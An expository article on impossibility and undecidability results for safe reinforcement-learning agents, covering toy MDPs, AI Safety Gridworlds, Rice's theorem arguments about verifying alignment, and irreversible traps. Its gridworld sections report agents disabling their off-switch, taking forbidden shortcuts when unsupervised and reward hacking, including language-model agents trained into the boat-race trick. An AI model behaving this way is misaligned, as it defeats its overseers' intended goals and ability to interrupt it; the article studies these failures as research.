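# Impossibility results for safe reinforcement-learning agents in toy environments, and how they differ from general undecidability theorems

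## Reinforcement learning, toy environments and the form of a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The designer supplies the reward, but the agent may collect it in ways the designer never wanted, or do damage while it is still learning. Safety researchers would like to prove, before anyone switches the agent on, that it will do neither. For several natural requirements no such proof can exist, because every possible agent fails in some environment. The environments in these impossibility proofs are tiny, often with two or three states. Better known limits on computing, such as Rice's theorem, concern what one can decide about arbitrary programs. The toy-environment results concern an environment and a requirement that a designer can write down, and each depends on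 assumptions that the designer may be able to change.

### A world with two rooms

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A simple example is a robot in a building with two rooms, Left and Right. The robot starts in Left, and at each step it can stay or cross to the other room. Crossing always works. The reward is 0.5 for staying in Left, 1 for staying in Right, and 0 for crossing.

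A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, based on the current state or the whole history so far. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets this as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 a run lasts about ten steps on average. The value of a policy is its expected return. The policy of never leaving Left has value 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. The policy of crossing at once and then staying earns nothing on the first step and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 afterwards, which is the highest value any policy can achieve here.

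There is a second way to get the same numbers, and several impossibility proofs depend on it. The visit count of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted like later rewards:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big]$$

The value is a sum of rewards over time. Group the terms by state and action instead of by date, and it becomes the reward of each pair times its visit count, added up:

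$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a) = \langle R, F^{\pi} \rangle$$

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the equation in this form, as an inner product of two lists of numbers. For the robot, each list has four entries.

| | Left, stay | Left, cross | Right, stay | Right, cross | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
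| Counts: always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Counts: cross once, then stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Counts: toss a coin in Left, stay in Right | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 8.64 |

Every row of counts adds up to ten, the robot's discounted lifetime. The counts must also balance. For example, the total for Left equals 1, because the robot starts there, plus 0.9 times the counts of the two pairs that lead to Left. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such linear constraints define a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides. The best policy corresponds to the point of this solid furthest in the direction of the reward.

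Now suppose the robot cannot tell the rooms apart. The model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only signals about the state. The robot starts in either room with equal chance, both rooms look alike to its camera, and only the owner sees the reward. Staying earns 0.75 a step on average and the robot learns nothing by crossing, so its best policy is to stay put, with value 7.5. A robot that could see which room it was in would average 9.5, and no policy can close that gap of 2 without the missing information. In a general POMDP the agent has to keep a probability for every possible state and update it with each signal, and Murphy calls exact solution "wildly intractable".

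### Two ways to measure learning

A learning agent does not know which MDP it is in. It knows at most an environment class, the set of worlds it might face, such as two rooms with unknown rewards. Regret measures how much less reward the agent gets than a reference policy, usually the best policy for the world it is actually in. Without discounting, the robot that never leaves Left has a regret of T/2 − 1 after T steps. This grows in proportion to time, which means the robot is not learning. For small MDPs that restart every H steps, the best achievable worst-case regret is, according to Murphy, of order √(HSAT) for S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. The restarts matter because each one erases the effect of a bad move. Without them, a single action can determine everything that follows, as the first action does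 in the Heaven or Hell problem.

The other common measure is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, under which the learned policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best after a bounded number of samples. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, use a version that counts mistakes: with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the agent falls short by more than ε stays below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, such as a small probability p that the door between the robot's rooms opens, because the robot does not know them. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) keeps this restriction for objectives other than summed reward, but allows the bound to be any function of the permitted quantities, not just a polynomial.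 Statistical failure then means that no finite number of samples suffices.

Neither a regret bound nor a PAC guarantee quite matches what a hospital would need. Dann et al. give the example of drug treatment, where a regret bound does not distinguish between a few severe complications and many mild side effects. An agent with optimal regret may give the worst possible treatment infinitely often, as long as it does so ever more rarely, and an agent with a PAC guarantee may remain ε/2 short of the best forever. The choice of criterion is therefore a safety decision, and some impossibility results depend entirely on it.

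### Nine small grids

A toy environment is a model world small enough to write down in full, built to isolate one safety problem. The best known collection is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, which contains nine environments. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. The agent sees a reward and learns from it, while a second score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted, including safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds* uses the term "specification problem" for environments where the two scores differ, so that the visible reward is a proxy for the true one. Environments where the scores are the same pose a "robustness problem", in which the difficulty is earning the reward under awkward conditions.

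| Grid | What can go wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | The agent presses a button that disables its own interruption | Specification |
| Side effects | It pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out again | Specification |
| Absent supervisor | It takes a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | Specification |
| Boat race | It shuttles over one tile instead of sailing laps | Specification |
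| Tomato watering | It puts a bucket over its head, so that all plants look watered | Specification |
| Whisky and gold | It drinks whisky, which makes most of its later moves random | Robustness |
| Lava world | The lava has moved since training | Robustness |
| Friend or foe | Someone hostile chooses which box holds the prize | Robustness |
| Island navigation | It steps into the water while still learning | Robustness |

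In the boat race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track, so the visible reward gives the agent no reason to prefer laps.

In 2017, two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high reward on four of the five specification grids but scored badly on the hidden function. In the lava world, whose test map differs from the training map by a one-cell shift, both averaged below −70.

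Much newer agents still fail in these grids. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text for language models. On the absent-supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. In the boat race, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters converged on the back-and-forth trick, with about 22 points of visible reward and close to 0 of hidden reward. The same models had not shown this gap before training.

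But another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps without training or any description of the task. When the experimenters told a related model that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Missing information therefore explains part of the failure. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids to test whether language-model agents can work out unstated safety rules from experience.

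Experiments of this kind show only what particular agents do. Leike and his co-authors wrote that "a test suite can only point out the presence of a problem". A better agent might pass where A2C scored low, and Qwen3 might fail in the next grid despite its high score. Settling either question requires a statement about all agents, or about all the worlds in a class.

### What a guarantee promises and how it can fail

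A provable guarantee has four parts: one agent π, a class of environments 𝓜, a criterion C and a probability. It asserts that

$$\exists\, \pi\ \ \forall M \in \mathcal{M}:\quad \Pr_{M,\pi}(C) \ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

In words, a single agent meets the criterion with high probability in every environment of the class. The order of "a single agent" and "every environment" matters because each version of the two rooms has a good policy, which someone who knew the version could install, whereas the guarantee requires one agent that does well in every version. An impossibility result proves the negation, that for every agent there is some environment in the class where the criterion fails with probability greater than δ.

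Small worlds are therefore enough for a negative result. If no agent can cope with a class of two toy worlds, no agent can cope with any larger class that contains them, however realistic its other members. Positive results do not extend to larger classes in this way, and an agent that is safe in two rooms may be unsafe in three. The negative result applies only if the toy worlds belong in the class, so a designer who knows enough to rule one of them out can avoid it. A designer who only thinks one unlikely can assign probabilities to the worlds and maximise the average result, which Murphy contrasts with minimising the worst case. This approach gives up the guarantee for every environment, and its reliability depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

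In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort impossibility theorems by mechanism into deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability, with Rice's theorem under deduction. For reinforcement-learning agents, it is more useful to sort them by which part of the guarantee fails. Often the guarantee fails because the agent lacks information. For the robot that cannot tell its rooms apart, a right behaviour exists, but the robot has no way to find out which one it is.

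Sometimes no finite amount of experience can settle whether an agent meets the criterion. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an agent can have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the requirement is met. It also proves that all such finite-horizon requirements are learnable.

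Rewards can also be unable to express what the owner wants, however well the agent learns. Suppose the owner wants the robot to divide its discounted time exactly equally between the rooms. Value is linear in the visit counts, so any reward reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope of possible visit counts. The corners correspond to policies that never randomise, and none of these divides the time equally. So any reward that makes the equal split optimal also makes some unwanted policy optimal.

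Limited computation is a different obstacle from missing information, which a faster computer cannot supply. When computation is the obstacle, a good policy exists and an algorithm could find it, but the computation required grows very fast with the size of the problem. Such a hardness result leaves room for approximations and for small or specially structured cases.

### Two worlds that look the same

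Most impossibility results that arise because the agent lacks information have the same proof. Two environments form an indistinguishable pair if they require opposite behaviour but give the agent the same observations, or almost surely the same, whatever it does. An agent's choices can depend only on its observations and its own randomness, so it behaves the same way in both environments, or at least with the same probabilities, and any behaviour that is good in one is bad in the other.

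Consider a robot that doesn't know which of the two rooms its owner wants it in. In one world the owner gets 1 only for each step the robot spends in Right, and in the other only for each step it spends in Left. The robot's observations are identical in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its discounted time in the two rooms adds up to at most 10, while the best policies would earn 9 in the first world and 10 in the second. Its two shortfalls therefore sum to at least 9, and one of them is at least 4.5. In general, if the losses of any behaviour in two such worlds sum to at least c, every agent loses at least c/2 in one of them. Randomising can divide the loss differently between the worlds but cannot reduce the sum. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns, how large it is or how long it trains, so it also applies to agents that haven't been invented yet.

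Leike and his co-authors come close to this argument when they ask how the agent in the tomato grid should know that the bucket cell is not a sprinkler. The agent should enter the cell if it is a sprinkler and stay out if it is a bucket. Their grid is not quite an exact pair, because an agent that leaves the cell and finds the plants dry again has learned something about which world it is in. An exact pair needs a world where the agent can never make that second observation.

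Statisticians have long used a softer version, Le Cam's two-point method, which *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) sets in a common framework for learners that choose their own data. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) proves its lower bounds from a similar lemma, which states that the more two environments differ, the larger the sum of one policy's regrets in them must be. In these arguments the two environments are hard, but not impossible, to tell apart. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) considers slot machines with K arms, A of them optimal, and makes the gap between good and bad arms just too small to detect in T rounds. The learner must lose at least on the order of √(KT/A) on one of two machines. This loss grows more slowly than T, so the loss per round shrinks toward zero. With an exact pair, the loss per round need not shrink,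 because no amount of experience can tell the two environments apart.

Even two similar environments can be enough to rule out a guarantee. Dann et al. prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound, for small enough ε, and sublinear expected regret on all two-armed bandits. To meet the PAC bound, the agent must stop pulling an arm that looks worse after it has tried it finitely many times. On a second bandit, where that arm is the better one, there is some probability that the agent also stops pulling it and incurs regret forever. The conflict disappears if low regret is required with high probability instead of in expectation, and their algorithm, UBEV, satisfies both requirements.

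A designer can deal with an exact pair in other ways. They can give the agent an observation that differs between the two worlds, find grounds for excluding one world from the class, or add an action that is tolerable in both. Waiting for the owner is one such action, provided that the owner comes and waiting itself does no harm.

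## Undecidability theorems and what remains of them in finite environments

The robot with two rooms that look alike fails because it lacks information. An older family of impossibility theorems applies even when nothing is hidden. There is no general method for working out how a program will behave, even for an examiner with its complete source code and unlimited time to study it. These theorems are correct, but their consequences for a particular agent in a particular environment are much weaker than papers on AI safety often suggest when they cite them as proof that nobody can verify an advanced AI system.

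### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether the program will halt or run forever on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Suppose there were one, H. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

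A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For any one program, some algorithm does give the right answer, because either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct.

Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. A program's behaviour, in Rice's sense, is the output it gives for each input, if any. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

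The proof turns a behaviour checker into a halting checker. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives it in general form. Here it is for the property "answers every request acceptably":

1. Let Silent be a program that loops forever on every request. It never answers, so it lacks the property.
2. Let Good be any program that has the property.
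3. Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program B. On every request, B first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever Good would do.
4. If M halts on w, B behaves exactly like Good. If M doesn't halt, B never gets past its first line and behaves exactly like Silent.
5. A checker that classified B correctly would therefore reveal whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

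For a property that Silent does have, such as "never gives a harmful answer", the same proof works with a harmful program in place of Good.

All the doubt about B's safety comes from the unrelated program M on its first line. B contains no hidden intentions or complicated reasoning. The theorem applies only to checkers that must handle programs like B, which no developer would have a reason to build.

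### Three applications to alignment

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use a judge function that takes an input and the model's output and returns true or false, and they assume that it already captures what people want. Even then, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They also describe a model that runs such a verification algorithm on its own code and misbehaves if the algorithm classifies it as aligned, much as D does with H.

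Because the problem arises for arbitrary models, Melo and colleagues propose that developers start from a finite set of components with proofs of alignment and combine them only by operations that preserve the property. They also want architectures that always halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so with an input of L bits one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default. A language model loses this guarantee when a developer runs it in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge assessed only single outputs. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent into a terminal state after a limited number of steps.

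Halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For example, a program could take a number y as input, run M on w for y steps, and give a harmful answer only if M has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever gives a harmful answer is undecidable because it depends on whether M halts on w. A check becomes possible when both the inputs and the running time are limited, as in the L-bit example. A step counter limits both if the agent can receive only finitely many different observations at each step. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a decidable question may still have the answer "misaligned", and the judge function is hard to write.

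Gumbau Mezquita replies that an examiner can exhaustively check one fixed finite configuration, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can even list the first-order statements that hold in every finite structure. A designer with one known machine doesn't need a certificate for all possible configurations, but Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to rewrite itself may turn into any of them.

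The paper therefore adds a rule Φ that takes each program to its next version. It proves that, for suitable Φ, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program keeps its status, safe or unsafe, after the update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is known to be safe.

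An example from the paper shows that the last step does not follow. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input, and let Φ delete every answer except the one to input 0. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" gives the correct forecast for every program that is safe now. The theorem's undecidability came from not knowing whether the original program was safe.

The weaker claim that some update rules make future safety undecidable, even when the current program is known to be safe, does hold. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 on input 0, and the updated program runs the old one on input 1 before giving its answer. The updated program is then safe only if the old one halts on input 1, and knowing that the old one is safe doesn't tell us whether it does. Other update rules make the safety of the updated program obvious. A designer who controls the rule can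 refuse updates that make safety undecidable.

Another theorem in the paper states that for any verifier that only observes a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some program behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere. This program and one that behaves well everywhere form an indistinguishable pair, with the verifier in the agent's place. The theorem is a sound argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code.

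Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker may have modified, whether the agent will ever do something forbidden. The proof constructs an agent that idles while it simulates an arbitrary program P, and takes one forbidden action if P halts. A decision procedure for such agents would therefore solve the halting problem. An observer who waits long enough will see the forbidden action if P halts, but if P never halts, no amount of waiting can confirm that the agent is safe.

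Nayebi then limits the question to the first H steps, which makes it decidable. If each step involves a bounded computation with finitely many outcomes, one can list every possible run of length H and check each for a violation. The list may be enormous, but Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero.

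The proof supports a weaker claim than this. Its algorithm simulates the agent repeatedly and accepts it if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that violates the rules in 1% of runs would normally pass. A fast exact test would also be very surprising. Suppose an agent guesses a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehaves only if the guess is correct. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the test would quickly determine whether any such puzzle can be solved. Sampling can still give a useful statistical guarantee: if N independent runs show no violation, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N, or 0.1% for 3,000 runs.

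### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input and output. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) uses this limit to criticise a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which argued from computability theory that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. Two programs may give identical answers even though one takes a second and the other a year, or one briefly writes a secret into memory where an observer could read it. Fox argues that containment and morality depend on such details of how a program computes, so Rice's theorem alone cannot show that they are undecidable. Fox leaves open whether they are undecidable for other reasons. But if the question concerns one known input and a fixed number of steps, an examiner can answer it by running the program and watching what it does.

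Finite environments allow much more than this, including exact answers to questions with no time limit. Suppose a robot follows a fixed policy in a corridor. At each step it stays in the corridor with probability 0.9, falls into a hazard with probability 0.01, and reaches a safe exit with probability 0.09. The hazard and the exit are both permanent. Let x be the probability that it ever reaches the hazard. After one step the robot is either back where it started, with the same chance x as before, or its fate is settled. So

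$$x = 0.9\,x + 0.01, \qquad x = \frac{0.01}{0.1} = 0.1.$$

We can calculate this without simulating the robot forever. The risk within the first ten steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%, and over more steps it rises towards 10% without exceeding it.

The same method works for any policy with finite memory in a known finite MDP. Give every state s an unknown x_s, set it to 1 in the hazard and to 0 wherever the hazard is unreachable, and write one equation for each remaining state:

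$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'}$$

One first has to follow the possible transitions to find the states that cannot lead to harm. A robot that stays in one harmless state forever gives the equation x = x, which every number satisfies, although the right answer is 0. Once the values for those states are set to 0, the equations have a single solution, and a laptop can solve a thousand of them almost instantly.

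Rice's theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns programs with unlimited memory, which can pass through infinitely many configurations. This environment has finitely many, so we can use algebra to calculate the chance that the agent ever falls into the hazard. The result is only as accurate as the model, however. If the true chance of falling into the hazard is between 0.005 and 0.015 per step, and the chance of a safe exit is still 0.09, the lifetime risk is between 5.3% and 14.3%.

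Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must judge any program it is given, but a designer can also choose to write programs in a form that a checker can handle, and discard the rest. Type checkers in ordinary programming languages work this way. They reject some harmless programs to ensure that no program with a certain kind of error gets through. In general, a checker may answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is always right and never answers "don't know".

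Gumbau Mezquita discusses several methods of this sort. One is proof-carrying code, in which a program must come with a proof of its own safety that a simple checker can verify. The paper describes these methods as sacrifices, which is fair, but with proof-carrying code the designer gives up only some safe and useful programs, and the guarantee still holds for the programs that are accepted.

### Finite does not mean easy

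The corridor calculation evaluated one given policy in a world with visible states and known probabilities. Other questions about finite worlds take far more computation to answer.

| Question about a known finite world | Cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|
| How risky is this policy in an MDP? | One linear equation per state |
| What is the best policy in an MDP? | Polynomial time |
| Which exploration policy is best, among those that keep a way back, when several MDPs are possible? | NP-hard |
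| What is the best policy in a POMDP over a limited number of steps? | PSPACE-hard |
| Can any policy in a POMDP succeed with more than a given probability, with no time limit? | Undecidable |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding an optimal policy for a known MDP takes polynomial time, whether the criterion is total reward over a finite horizon, discounted reward or average reward. For a POMDP, they showed that deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward over T steps is PSPACE-complete, even if T is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. The general methods for solving them take exponential time in the worst case, but they do solve them, so the theorem is a hardness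 result rather than an impossibility result.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved a related result in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their agent does not know which MDP it is in, but it has a known belief that assigns a probability to each candidate. They call a policy safe if the probability that the agent can return to its starting point stays at or above a chosen level. Finding the best safe exploration policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They therefore gave an efficient algorithm that searches only part of the safe set. It may miss the best policy, but the policy it returns is safe under the belief.

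A small puzzle shows where this kind of hardness comes from. A robot must find its charger by going through at most two rooms in a row, each with a left and a right door. It is in one of several equally likely buildings that look identical. In each building, some doors lead straight to the charger and the others lead onward. If the robot leaves the second room without finding the charger, it is lost.

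| Building | Door to the charger in room 1 | Door to the charger in room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Left |
| B | Right | Left |
| C | Left | Right |
| D | Right | Right |

If only buildings A, B and C are possible, going left twice always gets the robot home. If D is possible too, each of the four routes fails in exactly one building, and no policy gets the robot home with probability above 3/4. Learning along the way can't help, because the robot observes only that it isn't home yet.

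The difficulty is finding one route that works in every building. Each room corresponds to a logical variable and each building to a condition on those variables. With many rooms and three useful doors per building, finding a route that is sure to work is therefore the satisfiability problem 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used a similar construction for POMDPs but let chance make the choice at some steps. The agent then needs a good response to every combination of chance events, which raises the difficulty from NP to PSPACE.

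Without a time limit, planning can be undecidable even in finite worlds. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999). Given a finite planning problem and a threshold, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold. They proved the same for the existence of policies in infinite-horizon POMDPs under discounted, undiscounted and average reward, and also when the aim is to avoid certain states, which is a simple safety requirement. Their proof builds on an earlier undecidability result about probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of letters and change state at random. It treats the automaton's states as states of the world and its letters as the agent's actions.

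A world with finitely many states can give rise to this because the agent can hold infinitely many different beliefs about those states. Suppose the robot that cannot tell Left from Right believes it is in Right with probability p. One action moves it from Left to Right half the time and otherwise leaves it where it is, so p becomes 1/2 + p/2. A second action does the reverse, so p becomes p/2. Starting from p = 0, the sequence first, second, first gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which in binary are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101. Each action puts a new digit at the front, so this one number records everything the robot has done. The undecidability proof needs far more than two rooms, but it relies on beliefs as unlimited memory in the same way.

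The difference between finding a policy and checking one matters for safety. The theorem of Madani and colleagues concerns whether any good policy exists. If a designer proposes a particular controller with finite memory, the corridor method can also check it, using one equation for each combination of world state and memory state. Three world states and four memory states require at most twelve equations.

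When rewards are discounted, an algorithm can also approximate the best value. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after step 66 are worth less than 0.01 in total, so the algorithm can find the best value to within 0.01 by looking 66 steps ahead. This may take a very long time, but it is computable, and only the exact comparison of the best value with a threshold is undecidable.

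### No free lunch

The other general theorems that authors often cite are David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, which concern learning from limited experience. The version for optimisation, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, considers algorithms that search a finite set of points for good values and never try the same point twice. Let d be a possible sequence of values seen in m trials. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

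$$\sum_f \Pr(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f \Pr(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all functions f from the points to the possible values. Averaged over every conceivable problem with equal weight, all search algorithms perform the same. A companion theorem for prediction covers errors on inputs that the learner has not yet seen.

Suppose a building has four rooms, each either safe or dangerous, and a robot has found the first two safe. If the four possible combinations for the other two rooms have equal weight, a robot that predicts "safe" for both gets half its predictions right on average, and so does one that predicts "dangerous". The first two rooms therefore give no information about the others. Every world has a mirror image that matches it in the visited rooms and reverses the others, so this is the argument from indistinguishable pairs applied to all worlds at once. Brcic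 and Yampolskiy connect the theorems with Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, in which the same evidence supports both the hypothesis that a pattern will continue and the hypothesis that it will change tomorrow.

The result depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that the unvisited part of the world has no connection with the visited part. There is good reason to reject that assumption for a robot in a real building. If dangerous rooms tend to be next to each other, two safe rooms are evidence about the third. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe performance as an inner product of the algorithm and the probabilities of the problems it might face, so an algorithm can do better than average if it suits the likely problems. Their table of theorems also includes proven "free lunches", for example in continuous spaces. Wolpert's theorem implies that a learning guarantee always needs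 some assumption about the environment. It does not show which assumption is safe, and its variant for false reward signals has to specify its own class of worlds.

### A sweeping argument and its premises

Some papers combine complexity theory with broader claims to argue that safe AI is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is an ambitious example that presents five mathematical "pillars of impossibility". Its premises include that systems can implement any yes-or-no function on m inputs, that safety means no catastrophe on any input, and that society will demand ever lower error rates as AI becomes more capable.

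The computational pillar contains a genuine hardness proof. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is therefore perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for statements about all cases. The proof extends to a non-zero error tolerance only if that tolerance is below 2^−m, the error rate of a policy that fails on a single input.

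Yao then sets the required tolerance at one in a billion and argues that this is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof covers that tolerance only for systems with 29 or fewer input bits, because with m input bits it stops applying once 2^−m falls below the tolerance. Such systems have at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger systems, about three billion tests on random inputs without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

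Yao replies that a capable system or an adversary will search for the inputs that cause failures, so random tests miss the failures that matter. This worry is serious, and it brings back the demand for zero errors. Checking a policy then becomes hard, but only in the worst case over policies built from arbitrary formulas. A designer can again choose a policy whose structure makes checking easier.

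Yao's geometric argument fails. It claims that the neural networks that are safe with a margin of at least ε form a set of measure zero, so that a random choice of weights would never produce one. The proof changes the weights slightly to push the margin below ε. But Yao assumes that the margin is a continuous function of the weights, so a network whose margin is strictly above ε stays above it under every sufficiently small change. Each such network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks, and that region has positive measure. Yao's own simulation is also evidence against the claim, since about 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01.

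Another calculation puts the fraction of safe policies at one in 2^(2^m) by assuming that exactly one function is safe, but in most tasks many different behaviours are acceptable. If only ten of the inputs are dangerous and each of those has one acceptable answer out of two, the fraction is one in 2^10, or about 0.1%, however many harmless inputs there are. A small fraction also doesn't show that safe policies are hard to find, because engineers don't pick policies at random. They can write programs that sort a list correctly, even though such programs are a tiny fraction of all programs.

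Yao opens with an informal argument that the theorems are meant to confirm. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but to teach a rule safely they would need examples that cover it completely, which would require already knowing the rule. The argument assumes that a learner can never extend a rule correctly beyond its examples, which is close to weighting every possible continuation equally, as Wolpert does. Learners do generalise, though not always correctly, and how far one can rely on them depends on their environments and on the consequences of a wrong guess.

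## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning allow for many wrong guesses because they assume the learner can always try again. Without that assumption, two states, one with permanent reward and one with permanent loss, are enough for an impossibility proof.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the Heaven or Hell problem to show why learning in an unknown MDP is hopeless without further assumptions. In this problem, a robot faces two buttons. One leads to a state called Heaven, where every later step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives a reward of 0. The robot can never leave either state, and nothing it observes before pressing a button indicates which is which.

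Let button 1 lead to Heaven in world A and to Hell in world B, and suppose the agent presses button 1 with probability x. Over T steps, the first of which pays nothing, an agent that knew its world would collect T − 1. The learner's expected regret is

$$\text{Reg}_A = (1-x)(T-1), \qquad \text{Reg}_B = x\,(T-1).$$

The two losses add up to T − 1 for every x, so the agent loses at least half the available reward in one of the worlds. Over 1,001 steps, an agent that tosses a coin loses an average of 500 in either world. An agent that presses button 1 nine times out of ten loses an average of 100 in A and 900 in B. Worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T, whatever the agent does.

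The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart until it takes its first action. One step after pressing, it knows exactly which world it is in, but by then it is too late to undo a mistake.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a variant in which the agent can earn reward from the start. In one world, the first action pays 1 and keeps the agent where it is, while the second sends it permanently to a state that pays 0. In the other world, the two actions swap roles. Kosoy calls the second state a trap, meaning that regret must grow linearly once the agent enters it.

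### How standard theory avoids traps

Algorithms with sublinear regret do exist, because their guarantees exclude problems like this one, for example by assuming that the agent is reset. If the robot returns to the buttons every 100 steps, it loses 99 units of reward after a wrong press and presses the right button from then on. This is a fair model of a video game, but not of driving, where a fatal crash cannot be undone.

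Another way is to assume a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no damage is permanent. If Hell has an exit that takes 50 steps to reach, a wrong press loses the robot about 50 steps' worth of reward, however long it runs afterwards. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* contrasts such worlds with multichain MDPs, where the agent may end up in one of several separate regions, some worse than others. The 2026 paper gives the example of a robot that descends a steep slope and can't climb back.

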